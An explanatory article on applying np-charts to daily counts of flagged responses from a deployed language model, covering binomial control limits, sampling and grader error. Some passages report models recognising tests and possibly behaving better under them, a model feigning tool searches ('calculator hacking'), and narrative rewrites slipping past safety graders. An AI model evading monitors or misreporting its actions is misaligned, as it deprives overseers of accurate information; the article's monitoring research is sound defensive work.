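# Monitoring the number of flagged outputs from a deployed language model with an np-chart

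## What an np-chart is and what it would watch in a deployed model

An np-chart is a graph for monitoring a process whose outputs each pass or fail a check. Each point shows how many units failed in one sample, and all samples are the same size. Two horizontal lines mark how far the number can move before someone should look for a reason. The np-chart is a type of control chart, a tool that began in manufacturing in the Bell telephone system in the 1920s. In a deployed language model, the units can be the model's responses, and a response fails if it breaks the operator's content policy.

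Suppose a company draws 10,000 responses at random from each day's use of its model and passes them to a grader, which is a classifier, another language model or a person that decides whether a response is harmful or against policy. Over a long quiet period, the grader has flagged an average of 6 responses a day. Yesterday it flagged 6, and today it flagged 11. The increase may not mean that the model has changed, because an unchanged model will produce 3 flags on some days and 9 on others. An np-chart gives the company a rule it can apply each day to decide whether a count like 11 deserves an investigation.

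### Chance variation and variation with a findable cause

Walter Shewhart, who worked on the reliability of Bell's telephone equipment, introduced the control chart in an internal memo in May 1924. His 1926 paper *Quality Control Charts* starts from the fact that a manufacturer cannot make all units of a product identical, however carefully it defines the procedure. Humidity, temperature, machine wear and the condition of the workers all fluctuate, and together they cause variation that nobody can trace to a single source. Shewhart called these chance causes. He called a product "controlled" when it varies from one period to the next by no more than chance causes can account for. Variation beyond that points to an assignable cause, which an engineer can hope to find and remove. His *Quality Control* (1927) gave methods for detecting assignable causes from inspection data. The statistician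 W. Edwards Deming later called the two kinds "common" and "special" causes, and many textbooks use his terms.

For a deployed model, the chance causes include which people write in that day, what they ask, the randomness in how the model picks each word, and which 10,000 responses end up in the sample. An assignable cause might be a new model version, an edit to the system prompt (the standing instructions the operator places before every conversation), or forum users sharing a trick for getting around the safeguards. It might also be a change in the grader while the model stays the same.

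An operator who mistakes chance variation for a real change will roll back a harmless release or rewrite a prompt that was working. Bell's engineers had already learned that continually adjusting a process in response to each failure increased variation and made quality worse. The opposite mistake, attributing a real change to chance, leaves users exposed to the change for longer.

A classroom exercise in SPC for Excel's *np Control Charts* (2009) shows how much counts can vary by chance. Six workers each scoop 50 beads from a bowl of red and white beads once a day for four days, and every red bead counts as a defect. The counts range from 5 to 16. One worker, Sue, drew 10 red beads on the first day and 16 on the second. The increase was due to chance, so she could not have explained it to a manager who asked.

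### The binomial model and the control limits

To judge whether 11 is too many, the operator needs to know how much the count varies by chance alone. The np-chart uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in a sample. This distribution assumes that the items are independent and that each has the same probability of being defective, which Reynolds gives as the usual assumptions for items from a process. For a language model, independence means that a flag on one response doesn't change the probability of a flag on any other. The second assumption means that every response in the batch has the same probability of being flagged, the baseline rate p0. Real traffic can violate both assumptions, since one user may send a run of similar requests and some requests carry far more risk than others. Later sections deal with each problem.

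If the assumptions hold, the probability of exactly k flags in a batch of n responses is

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p0^k × (1 − p0)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k responses get the flags. With n = 10,000 and p0 = 0.0006, an unchanged model produces exactly 6 flags on about 16% of days. It produces 11 or more on about 4% of days, or some fifteen times a year. Today's count is therefore unusual without being strange, and an operator who investigated every such day would spend much of the year chasing nothing.

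The chart reduces this distribution to three lines. Each response adds either 1 or 0 to the count, with mean p0 and variance p0(1 − p0). The means of n responses add up to np0, the expected count, and that is the centre line. If the responses are independent their variances add up as well, to np0(1 − p0), and the square root of that sum is the standard deviation of the count. The control limits lie three standard deviations either side of the centre:

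np0 ± 3√(np0(1 − p0))

When flags are rare, 1 − p0 is almost 1, so the standard deviation is close to the square root of the expected count. The flag count therefore varies more in a larger batch, but less relative to the centre line.

In the bead data, the workers drew 229 red beads in 24 scoops, an average of 9.54 per scoop, so the estimated chance of red is about 0.19. The formula then gives limits of roughly 1.2 and 17.9. All 24 counts, including Sue's 16, fall between them, and SPC for Excel concludes that the process is in control. In the running example, the daily count of 11 flags also falls inside the limits, which are calculated later.

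Three standard deviations is a convention. For a quantity that follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, 99.73% of values fall within that distance of the mean. Shewhart held that the justification for such a criterion had to come from evidence that it worked, and he did not base the choice on this percentage. The bell curve is also only a rough guide when the expected count is as low as 6, because the binomial distribution then has a longer tail of high counts than of low ones.

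An np-chart can signal when the number of flags is unusually high or unusually low. Reynolds notes that most quality control aims mainly to detect an increase in p, since an increase means worse quality. The same holds for harmful responses. A sudden fall in flags still deserves attention, because it could mean that the grader has stopped recognising violations.

The np-chart is easy to confuse with two related charts. A p-chart plots the fraction of units that fail, so it suits batches whose size varies from day to day. A c-chart counts individual faults, so a response that broke three rules would add three to a c-chart but only one to an np-chart.

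### The baseline period and the monitoring period

The operator needs a value for p0 to use the formula, so quality engineers divide the work into two stages, Phase I and Phase II. Woodall, in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, describes Phase I as the analysis of historical data to check that the process was stable and to estimate the values used to set the later chart's limits. In the running example, this is the baseline period, a stretch of past batches in which the operator can find no sign of a shift. The figure of 60 per 100,000 comes from those batches. According to SPC for Excel, a chart can start with as few as five or six samples, provided the user keeps recalculating the average and the limits until there are about 20.

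In Phase II, the monitoring period, the operator keeps the limits fixed and compares each new batch with them. Keeping the phases separate prevents a rise in harmful responses from shifting the limits used to detect it. If the operator recalculated p0 every evening with that day's flags included, a slow rise in the flag rate would also raise the centre line and the limits.

The two stages also need different measures of performance. A baseline analysis looks once at a fixed set of batches, so a sensible measure is the probability that the whole set produces a signal by chance. Monitoring has no fixed end. Woodall points out that repeated sequential tests will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one, and likewise any np-chart that runs long enough will give a false alarm, meaning a signal when the underlying rate has not changed. The useful measure for monitoring is therefore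 how long the chart runs before a false alarm.

The usual measure of how often a chart signals is the average run length, the mean number of batches until a signal. If batches are independent and each has the same chance α of giving a signal, the first signal comes at batch t with probability (1 − α)^(t − 1) × α, so the average run length is 1/α. Three-sigma limits on a normally distributed quantity give α = 0.0027 and an average run length of 370.4, the nominal value that *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) uses as its target. With one batch a day, that is about one false alarm a year.

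The run length before a false alarm averages 370 daily batches but varies widely, with many short runs and a few very long ones. At α = 0.0027, half of all first false alarms arrive within about 256 batches, and the chance of one in the first 30 batches is about 8%. An alarm in the second week is therefore not, by its timing alone, a reason to conclude that the limits are wrong.

The average run length also describes how quickly the chart detects a real change. If the flag rate rises and stays up, so that each batch has a one-in-five chance of crossing the upper limit, the average run length falls to five batches, or five days in the running example. A good chart has a long average run length while the rate is unchanged and a short one after a rise that matters, but widening the limits lengthens both.

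The calculations above treat p0 as known, but in practice it is an estimate. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that limits fitted to a baseline sample are themselves random, and that every later observation shares their error. The 2025 paper on times between events simulated a different kind of control chart with baselines of 30 to 8,000 samples. At least half of the resulting charts had an average run length below the intended 370.4, so they gave false alarms too often, and the average came close to the target only with baselines of more than 5,000 samples. Those sample sizes do not apply to counts of flags, but baseline error affects an np-chart in the same way. If the baseline weeks happened to have unusually few flags, the upper limit will be too low, and the chart will keep giving too many false alarms until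 the limit is revised.

### What the chart would watch

An np-chart tracks the rate of flagged outputs across a whole deployment. It doesn't block individual responses, so protecting a user from a harmful one requires other tools. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, concerns monitors that judge a single output while the model is still producing it. It also describes statistical methods that test, at every step of a deployment, whether the risk remains acceptable. An np-chart shows only whether the rate has moved away from its baseline, so a model with a steady but unacceptable rate of harmful responses would show no shift on the chart.

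The chart also needs a check that stays the same from batch to batch, but much review of deployed systems changes over time. *MATRI* (2026) describes weekly reviews of conversations with a multilingual maternal health assistant, which looked for problems such as missed emergencies, needless escalation and calculation errors. The reviewers wanted to discover recurring failures and improve the system, so they changed the protocol as they found new kinds of failure. This is a sensible way to find unexpected problems, but a chart of the weekly totals would mean little, because a rise could come from the model or from reviewers checking for more kinds of failure.

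OpenAI has published flag rates for ChatGPT responses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a language model with a fixed prompt for each category to grade responses from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the grader found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses, close to the 60 in the running example. Other categories of disallowed content ranged from 3.7 for self-harm to 110.2 for sexual content. Rates also changed between releases. Harassment rose from 32.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 70.4 with GPT-5.1, which would have raised the expected count in a batch of 10,000 from about 3 to about 7.

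### How far anyone has applied the method

Control charts for rare failures have a long record outside factories. Woodall mentions that health-care staff can use them to monitor hospital infection rates and patient falls, for example. The case for using them on language models so far rests mostly on argument.

The fullest version of this idea is in Xie (2026), *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, an invited discussion for *The American Statistician*. Xie proposes treating the trustworthy deployment of language models as a problem of statistical process control. A system that behaves acceptably at first may not continue to, because prompts and user populations shift, the documents it retrieves from change, updates alter the model, and attackers appear. Xie expects patterns of unsafe responses to be among the behaviours that shift. Evaluation before release tests whether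 the system's answers are good, but the operator of a deployed system needs to know whether its behaviour has changed. To detect a change, the operator would choose a score that reflects a property such as safety, learn how the score behaves in a reference period, and raise an alarm the first time a statistic computed from the scores so far passes a threshold set to control false alarms. An alarm might lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature.

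An np-chart is about the simplest alarm that fits this description. Its score is the number of flags in a batch, its statistic is the latest score alone, and its threshold is the upper control limit. Xie makes a good case for monitoring over time, but a weaker one for this chart, because its binomial limits assume that responses are independent. Xie objects to treating a model's outputs as isolated pairs of prompt and response, since users adapt to earlier answers and their feedback shapes later ones.

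Xie reports no trial of an np-chart on flagged model outputs, and searches of preprints, PubMed and the wider web found none. The nearest published application is in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026), which puts Shewhart-style limits on a numerical summary of simulated agents' answers. Practitioners do recommend control charts for language models. tianpan.co's *Continuous Production Eval* (2026) advises them for averaged quality scores, and AgentSPC's *Statistical process control for AI* sets three-sigma limits on a daily hallucination rate, using illustrative figures to promote its own software. An operator who adopts an np-chart today relies on binomial arithmetic and experience from other fields.

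The OpenAI study used no control chart, but it comes closest to testing what an np-chart relies on. Williams and colleagues scored their forecasts of flag rates with a binomial model, the same model that underlies the np-chart. They also found that, for the typical category, flag rates varied more within a single release than from one release to the next. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments during deployment may explain part of the variation within a release, so some of it could have assignable causes, which a control chart is meant to detect. The rest would be a problem for any operator who wants to set p0 once and leave it unchanged.

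## Deciding what to count and drawing each batch

Before estimating a baseline rate, the operator has to decide what counts as one unit, what gets flagged and where each batch comes from. There is no standard for these choices. NIST, the US standards institute, held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems in 2025, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports a lack of trusted guidelines for methods and tools. One participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The operator can choose definitions that suit its product, but it has to keep them the same through the baseline and monitoring periods, because limits calculated for a count of responses do not fit a count of conversations.

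### The unit

The running example counts single responses, which is the simplest choice. Each response gets one verdict, and the flag rate does not rise just because conversations get longer. The grader can read earlier turns for context, as long as it judges only the sampled response.

An operator worried about harm that builds up over many turns may prefer to count conversations, flagging a conversation if any reply breaks the policy. The chance of a flag then depends on the conversation's length. If each reply independently has a 0.0006 chance of being flagged, a conversation with m replies is flagged with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^m, which is about 0.6% for ten replies and 1.2% for twenty. A new feature that doubled the length of conversations would almost double the count, even if no single reply had become riskier. The operator also needs a rule for when a conversation ends, since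 people return to old ones.

Counting users instead of messages shows how many people a problem affects, and it gives very different numbers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, a batch of 10,000 users would contain about seven with such signs, while a batch of 10,000 messages would contain about one. For suicide, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, though the definition for messages was broader. These figures describe signs of distress rather than harmful responses, but counting users instead of messages would affect a count of harmful responses in the same way. A count of users also needs a fixed time window, because someone has more chances to receive a bad response in a week than in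 a day.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) count views on the image-sharing platform Pinterest, because one harmful image can reach nobody or a million people. A chatbot response usually has one reader, so a count of responses is close to a count of exposures.

For agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, the whole task is often the only sensible unit to count. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls. An agent could delete the wrong files halfway through and end with a summary that seems fine, so a grader that read only the last message would miss the error. But tasks take longer to grade than responses, and a longer task has more chances to fail, just as a longer conversation does.

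### The flag

The operator can chart all policy categories together or give each its own chart. OpenAI found that some messages show more than one type of risk, so the separate counts can add up to more than the combined count.

A combined count can hide changes that cancel out. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, harassing and hateful responses became rarer and sexual ones more common, but the sum of the three rates that Williams and colleagues measured rose only from 161.4 to 162.5 per 100,000. Separate charts would have shown the shift, but rare categories have expected counts below one in a batch of 10,000, and every extra chart adds false alarms. If twenty independent charts each gave a false alarm every 370 days on average, the operator would get one about every 19 days. One combined chart, plus separate charts for the few categories that matter most, seems a reasonable compromise.

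Severity is harder to include, because an np-chart counts an insult the same as instructions for a weapon. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, suggest assigning a cost C_i to each kind of response and tracking the expected loss, the sum of p_i × C_i, where p_i is the share of responses of kind i. This measures risk better than a count does, but the binomial limits do not apply to it. An operator who wants to keep the np-chart can instead set a severity threshold and flag only outputs above it, perhaps with a second chart for the worst cases.

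Before grading the first batch, the operator should also decide how to flag mixed responses. Garcia-Lorite and Merino repeatedly asked a Gemini model to classify a borrower whose figures put him at medium risk. With one version of the prompt, some responses opened with "High risk" and then gave the correct answer. These would count as errors if the grader took the first answer, but every response was correct when judged as a whole. The same problem arises when a model starts to explain how to pick a lock and then refuses.

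Many products also have a filter that stops some responses before the user sees them. The operator can count violations among only the delivered responses, which measures what reaches users, or among all generated responses, which measures the model. Suppose a filter went from stopping 90% of violations to stopping 80%. The expected count of delivered violations would double from 6 to 12 per batch, while the expected count of generated violations would not change. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, measured OpenAI's models with all safeguards in place, so their rates describe the deployed system rather than the model alone. Delivered responses are the natural choice for protecting users, but logging the stopped ones as well will help the operator find the cause of a signal.

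### Where the batch comes from

A batch can be a sample of live traffic, the responses to a fixed set of prompts, or the current model's responses when the operator replays the openings of old conversations. The source determines which changes can affect the count.

| Source | New model version | Change in users or their requests | Change in the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live-traffic sample | Moves the count | Moves the count | Moves the count of delivered responses |
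| Fixed prompt set | Moves the count | No effect | Moves the count only if responses pass through the filter |
| Replayed openings | Moves the count | No effect until the operator refreshes the openings | Moves the count only if responses pass through the filter |

A change of grader moves the count for all of them.

Only live traffic shows what users receive. But the model, the users and the filter all affect the count, so a rise alone is not enough to identify which of them caused it.

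With a fixed prompt set, the operator puts the same prompts to the model for every batch, so a change in users cannot cause a change in the results. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports results from putting the same prompts to several chatbots every day. On six days in September, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Its answers changed on exactly those days, with comments about 16% longer and different scores for proposed reforms. Users were probably getting a different model or configuration under the same name. In a live sample, that change would have been mixed up with changes in what users asked on those days.

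A model's answers can vary by chance even when each batch repeats the same prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in which the same version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. To keep everything else constant, Garcia-Lorite and Merino fix the prompt and the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks words, and start each run in a fresh session. They found that small changes in wording strongly affected the answers, so an operator who edits a prompt needs a new baseline.

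In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran frozen public prompts on many models, for a few dollars or less per model, and found that the same coding model can behave differently depending on the program that runs it. An operator who wants to catch changes in the product should therefore send the prompts through the product, not straight to the model.

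A fixed set of prompts doesn't capture new user behavior. If a forum shares a way around the safeguards, the count won't change. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. If a model behaves better when tested, the count could stay low while its responses to real users get worse.

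Replaying old conversations avoids much of this. The operator takes a real conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the current model write the next response. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these replays as tests, about the same as for real traffic. But replays cannot show how users would react to the current model, because each replay ends after one response and the earlier replies may come from an older model. Old conversations also won't contain tricks that users have only recently started trying. Replacing them with newer conversations solves that problem but may change the baseline rate.

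Replays can also misestimate how often a behaviour occurs. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of one behaviour per 100,000 responses before looking at the real figures, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. A constant error would do little harm to a control chart, because the baseline would contain it too, but a change to the replay software partway through monitoring could cause a false alarm.

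### Drawing 10,000 responses from a day

A live-traffic batch should be a uniform random sample of all the day's eligible responses, so that each has the same chance of selection. Software can draw the sample without knowing in advance how many responses will arrive. It gives each response a random number on arrival, keeps the 10,000 with the highest numbers so far, and uses the ones it holds at midnight as the batch.

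Taking the first 10,000 responses after midnight is easier, but it samples only the people using the model then. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, sampled at random at about 144,000 a day. On desktop computers, work and careers were the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy ranked higher at night. The study did not measure harmful responses, but some topics carry more risk than others, so the flag rate probably also varies with the time of day.

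The early batch has other faults. If traffic doubles, the first 10,000 responses arrive in about half the time, and the mix of users may change even though the model has not. A faulty update released at noon would not affect that day's batch. Responses that arrive close together are also more likely to come from the same conversation, which undermines the assumption that they are independent. Random sampling across the day fixes these problems, but it does not remove differences between weekday and weekend traffic. In the Copilot data, programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends.

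Grading only the responses that users report would be worse. Dobi and colleagues point out that many harms go unreported and that some users do not report content they went looking for. On Pinterest, the measured share of views that went to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A count of reports would rise if the company made the report button larger, and it could stay flat while the model gave more harmful answers to people who wanted them.

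Some sampling schemes that work well for estimating a rate are unsuitable for an np-chart. Pinterest oversamples content that a separate model scores as risky, which raises the share of violations in the sample six- to elevenfold, and then corrects for the unequal chances of selection. This gives a sound estimate of the rate, but the raw count would shift whenever an engineer retrained the scoring model. The usual control limits also assume that the sample isn't weighted toward risky content.

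### OpenAI's procedure

In their June 2026 OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues needed a measurement that stayed the same before and after each release, and their procedure is a good model for drawing and grading batches. They sampled user turns (single messages from the user) uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, so a conversation with fifty turns was fifty times as likely to supply any given draw as a conversation with one. This is right for a rate per response, but it would give long conversations too much weight in a rate per conversation.

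The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, and most of the others covered forms of misalignment, such as lying about the results of a tool. Each category had its own grader prompt, which the team froze before making the forecasts. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the final assistant turn, so an earlier offensive reply did not count against a later one. After a release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic from the new model. For GPT-5.4, they graded about 700,000 conversations from a two-week window that began a week after release.

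Frozen graders can only find failures that someone has already described. GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that the team named calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The procedure therefore includes a separate audit for new kinds of misbehaviour, and any new category of interest gets a grader before the graders are frozen. An operator with an np-chart should run a similar audit, but start a new chart for any new category and leave the existing flag unchanged.

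The sample also covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded employees, Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (the interface through which developers' programs call the model), the coding agent Codex and conversations with file attachments. Williams and colleagues say that their rates best represent the traffic they included. These exclusions could matter because people who plan to misuse a model have an obvious reason to choose a temporary chat. A chart with the same exclusions would also miss an attack that came through the API.

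To turn this procedure into an np-chart, an operator would draw 10,000 user turns from each day's live traffic, grade the response to each with the frozen prompts and plot the number of flags.

### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

Outside researchers cannot sample a company's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to the release of their anonymised chats. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last response, and compared the flag rates with those in real traffic.

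The rates were off by a factor of about three on average. Williams and colleagues tested three of the models and found that the rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. WildChat did worst on failures linked to agents, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in other categories. This is unsurprising because about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% were just a single greeting.

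An outsider's chart would take its baseline from the same replayed conversations, so a constant error in the level would not matter much. It matters more whether a change in real traffic also appears in the replays, and the evidence for that is weaker. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. WildChat may be useful for detecting large changes in ordinary chat, but it is a poor guide to small ones. Outsiders may also be testing a different system, since OpenAI ran the replays through its full set of safeguards and a researcher using the API might not get all of them.

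### The written record

Operators need a record of how they produced each batch to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the measurement. The record should include the grader's model version and prompt, the policy text, the rules for which traffic was eligible, and the sampling method and period. It should also include the deployed model's version, decoding settings, system prompt and filter. Pinterest's system stores equivalents of most of these items for every daily run, along with the identity of each sampled item and the grader's output.

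Edits to the system prompt are easy to overlook because the operator may make them without releasing a new model. They may explain part of the variation that OpenAI found within releases. An operator who logs the date of each edit could compare it with the chart.

Graders change as well. OpenAI had to recompute some of GPT-5's older test results after changing its graders, and it warned in 2025 that updates to its definitions of sensitive conversations might make later figures not directly comparable with earlier ones. Recording a grader's version number helps only while that version is available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the fifteen models named in its own study were no longer available by August 2026. The operator should therefore keep the responses themselves, with enough of each conversation to grade them again. When a grader is about to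 become unavailable, its replacement can score the old batches to provide a new baseline.

Keeping conversations creates a privacy risk, which Rao and colleagues list among the barriers to monitoring. Pinterest holds its samples in access-controlled storage and deletes them after a set time. An operator that does the same needs to keep them long enough to cover the baseline batches.

Software should write the record wherever possible, because people can enter figures incorrectly. When Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts, someone entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The team later corrected the figure. An operator who made the same mistake with p0 would set the centre line at less than a third of its correct value.

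## How the grader's mistakes enter the count

An np-chart counts the responses a grader flags, so the grader's mistakes affect the count. The grader's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful response, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a safe one. Careful human reviewers applying the same policy usually determine which responses are harmful and which are safe.

### From the true rate to the flag rate

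Let θ be the share of responses that are truly harmful. A flag can arise because the response is harmful and the grader catches it, which has probability θ × sensitivity. It can also arise because the response is safe and the grader flags it anyway, which has probability (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). Adding the two gives

flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The running example has a baseline of 60 flags per 100,000 responses. Suppose instead that 60 per 100,000 is the rate of truly harmful responses, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags 54 of the 60 harmful ones and about 100 of the 99,940 safe ones. About 35% of the roughly 154 flagged responses are therefore harmful. In a batch of 10,000, the expected count is 15.4 flags.

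| Situation | Harmful per 100,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags per 100,000 | Share of flags truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 90% | 99.9% | 154 | 35% |
| Harm doubles | 120 | 90% | 99.9% | 208 | 52% |
| Specificity falls | 60 | 90% | 99.85% | 204 | 26% |
| Harm doubles and sensitivity halves | 120 | 45% | 99.9% | 154 | 35% |

If real harm doubles, the flag rate rises by only about a third, to 208. If specificity falls by 0.05 percentage points and harm stays the same, the flag rate rises to 204. Either change would look like a rise from about 15 flags to a little over 20 on the daily chart, so a reader could not tell from the chart which had happened. Such a small fall in specificity has this large an effect because safe responses outnumber harmful ones by more than 1,600 to one.

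### Constant errors and changing errors

If the grader's error rates stay constant, the chart remains valid, because p0 already reflects them. But the chart becomes less sensitive, because false flags add variation to the count without adding information about harm. With a perfect grader, a doubling of harm would move the expected count from 6 to 12, a shift of 2.4 standard deviations. With the grader above, the expected count moves from 15.4 to 20.8, a shift of 1.4 standard deviations. Under three-sigma limits, the average run length after the doubling is about 13 batches with this grader, compared with about 3 with a perfect one.

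Error rates that change are a bigger problem than constant ones. The fall in specificity in the table would produce a signal after about 16 batches on average, and the operator would look for a fault in a model that had not changed. Changes in the grader can also hide a real increase in harm. If sensitivity halved just as the rate of harmful outputs doubled, the flag rate would stay at 154. A rise in specificity from 99.9% to 99.954% would hide the same doubling, even though the grader had improved.

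A grader's error rates also depend on the text it reads, so they can change even if the grader stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses in other styles while keeping their meaning, and human annotators gave the rewritten versions almost exactly the same labels. When the responses were rewritten to read like stories, the share of harmful ones missed rose from 12% to 36% for one open-source safety grader and from 50% to 70% for another. Bullet points made little difference. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so these percentages are rough, and the graders are old. Still, a new release that writes in a more narrative style could lower the flag count without being any safer.

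Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, similarly found that a grader's error rates depend on the model under test. The paper measures a grader's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When the same grader marked biology answers as correct or incorrect, its J was 0.181 for one model's answers and 0.528 for another's. An operator that releases a new model therefore cannot assume the old error rates still apply.

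### How accurate language-model graders are

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared graders with human labels on 1,250 responses, each judged for four categories of harm, giving 5,000 decisions. Annotators judged 146 of these harmful. GPT-5, working from a written rubric, flagged 70 of the 146 and 233 of the 4,854 safe cases, for a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 95.2%. Its accuracy was 93.8%, but a grader that never flagged anything would have scored 97.1%. Many of its errors involved educational or explanatory text, or alarming words in a harmless context. Adding examples to its prompt did not solve the problem.

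Those error rates do not apply to live traffic. A specificity of 95.2% would produce about 4,800 false flags per 100,000 responses, whereas the grader that Williams and colleagues used at OpenAI flagged only 63.4 per 100,000 for harassment. False flags cannot outnumber all flags, so that grader's specificity on ChatGPT traffic must have been above 99.9%. Even at that specificity, most of the 63 flags could be false. Williams and colleagues used a different grader, but they also graded different material. Hu and colleagues used prompts written to cover every level of severity, so more of the responses were probably borderline, while most ChatGPT conversations are far from it. An operator therefore needs to measure its grader's error rates on its own traffic.

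Published error rates also need checking against the definitions. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a grader with two safety experts on 270 responses and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. These percentages correspond to 10 and 26 of all 270 responses. The reported precision and agreement imply that about 195 responses were harmful and 75 were safe, so sensitivity and specificity were both about 87%. The human standard is also imperfect, since the experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.692, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

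Overall agreement is a particularly poor guide when harm is rare. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented set of 100 clinical notes. The grader agrees with clinicians on 90 of them but misses all five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms.

### Freezing the grader

The easiest safeguard is to keep the grader's model version, prompt, policy text and decoding settings constant, along with the software that reads its verdicts. If any of these changes, the operator starts a new baseline.

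Upgrading the grader can also change its error rate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight language-model judges on four datasets with human labels. On a set of difficult comparisons between two responses, moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Four successive MiniMax releases showed no reliable improvement from one to the next. No judge was best on every dataset, so a newer grader may be better at some kinds of content and worse at others.

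Rewording the judge's instructions can have a larger effect than changing the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial systems that write clinical notes, in which a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

The software needs a fixed rule for verdicts it cannot parse. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the program treated an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened, which made large shifts in the results impossible to explain. If a harm grader's software counts unreadable verdicts as safe, a change in the format of the grader's replies will lower its sensitivity without anyone noticing. The operator should log the number of unreadable verdicts in each batch.

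Running the same grader several times and taking a majority vote does not help much, because the grader tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors in repeated votes. For the smallest grader they tested, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Rescoring stored outputs

Freezing the grader can fail when it runs on another company's servers, because the provider may change the model without changing its name. The operator can test for this by having the grader rescore a fixed set of human-labeled outputs with every batch. Because these outputs stay the same, any shift in their scores beyond the grader's randomness must come from a change in the grader.

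In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this idea on streams of 1,200 ratings of chatbot responses. Partway through each stream, Li replaced the judge, a Gemini model, with another version that gave slightly higher scores, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 stored items and one rescoring for every five positions in the stream, but in only 4 runs with 50 items and one rescoring for every 20 positions. On a second dataset, of summaries, the larger design detected the change in 50 of 60 runs.

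Too little rescoring can also cause a change in the judge to be attributed to the product. Li ran a second monitor on the product's own scores, and attributed a fall in them to the judge if the monitor on the stored items raised an alarm before the product monitor or soon after it. When Li simulated a much harsher judge with the smaller design, the product monitor usually raised its alarm well before the stored-item monitor, and the method wrongly attributed the fall to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

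The rescoring results also need limits designed for repeated checks. Li found that repeating a common test at the 5% level after every new observation gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

Li's judges rated quality, where most items carry some information, but a grader of rare harm needs a different stored set. The operator could keep 200 outputs that people have confirmed as harmful to monitor the grader's sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the expected number caught would fall from 180 to 160. A fall in specificity is harder to detect, because 200 ordinary safe outputs would produce an average of 0.2 false flags before the fall shown in the table and 0.3 after it.

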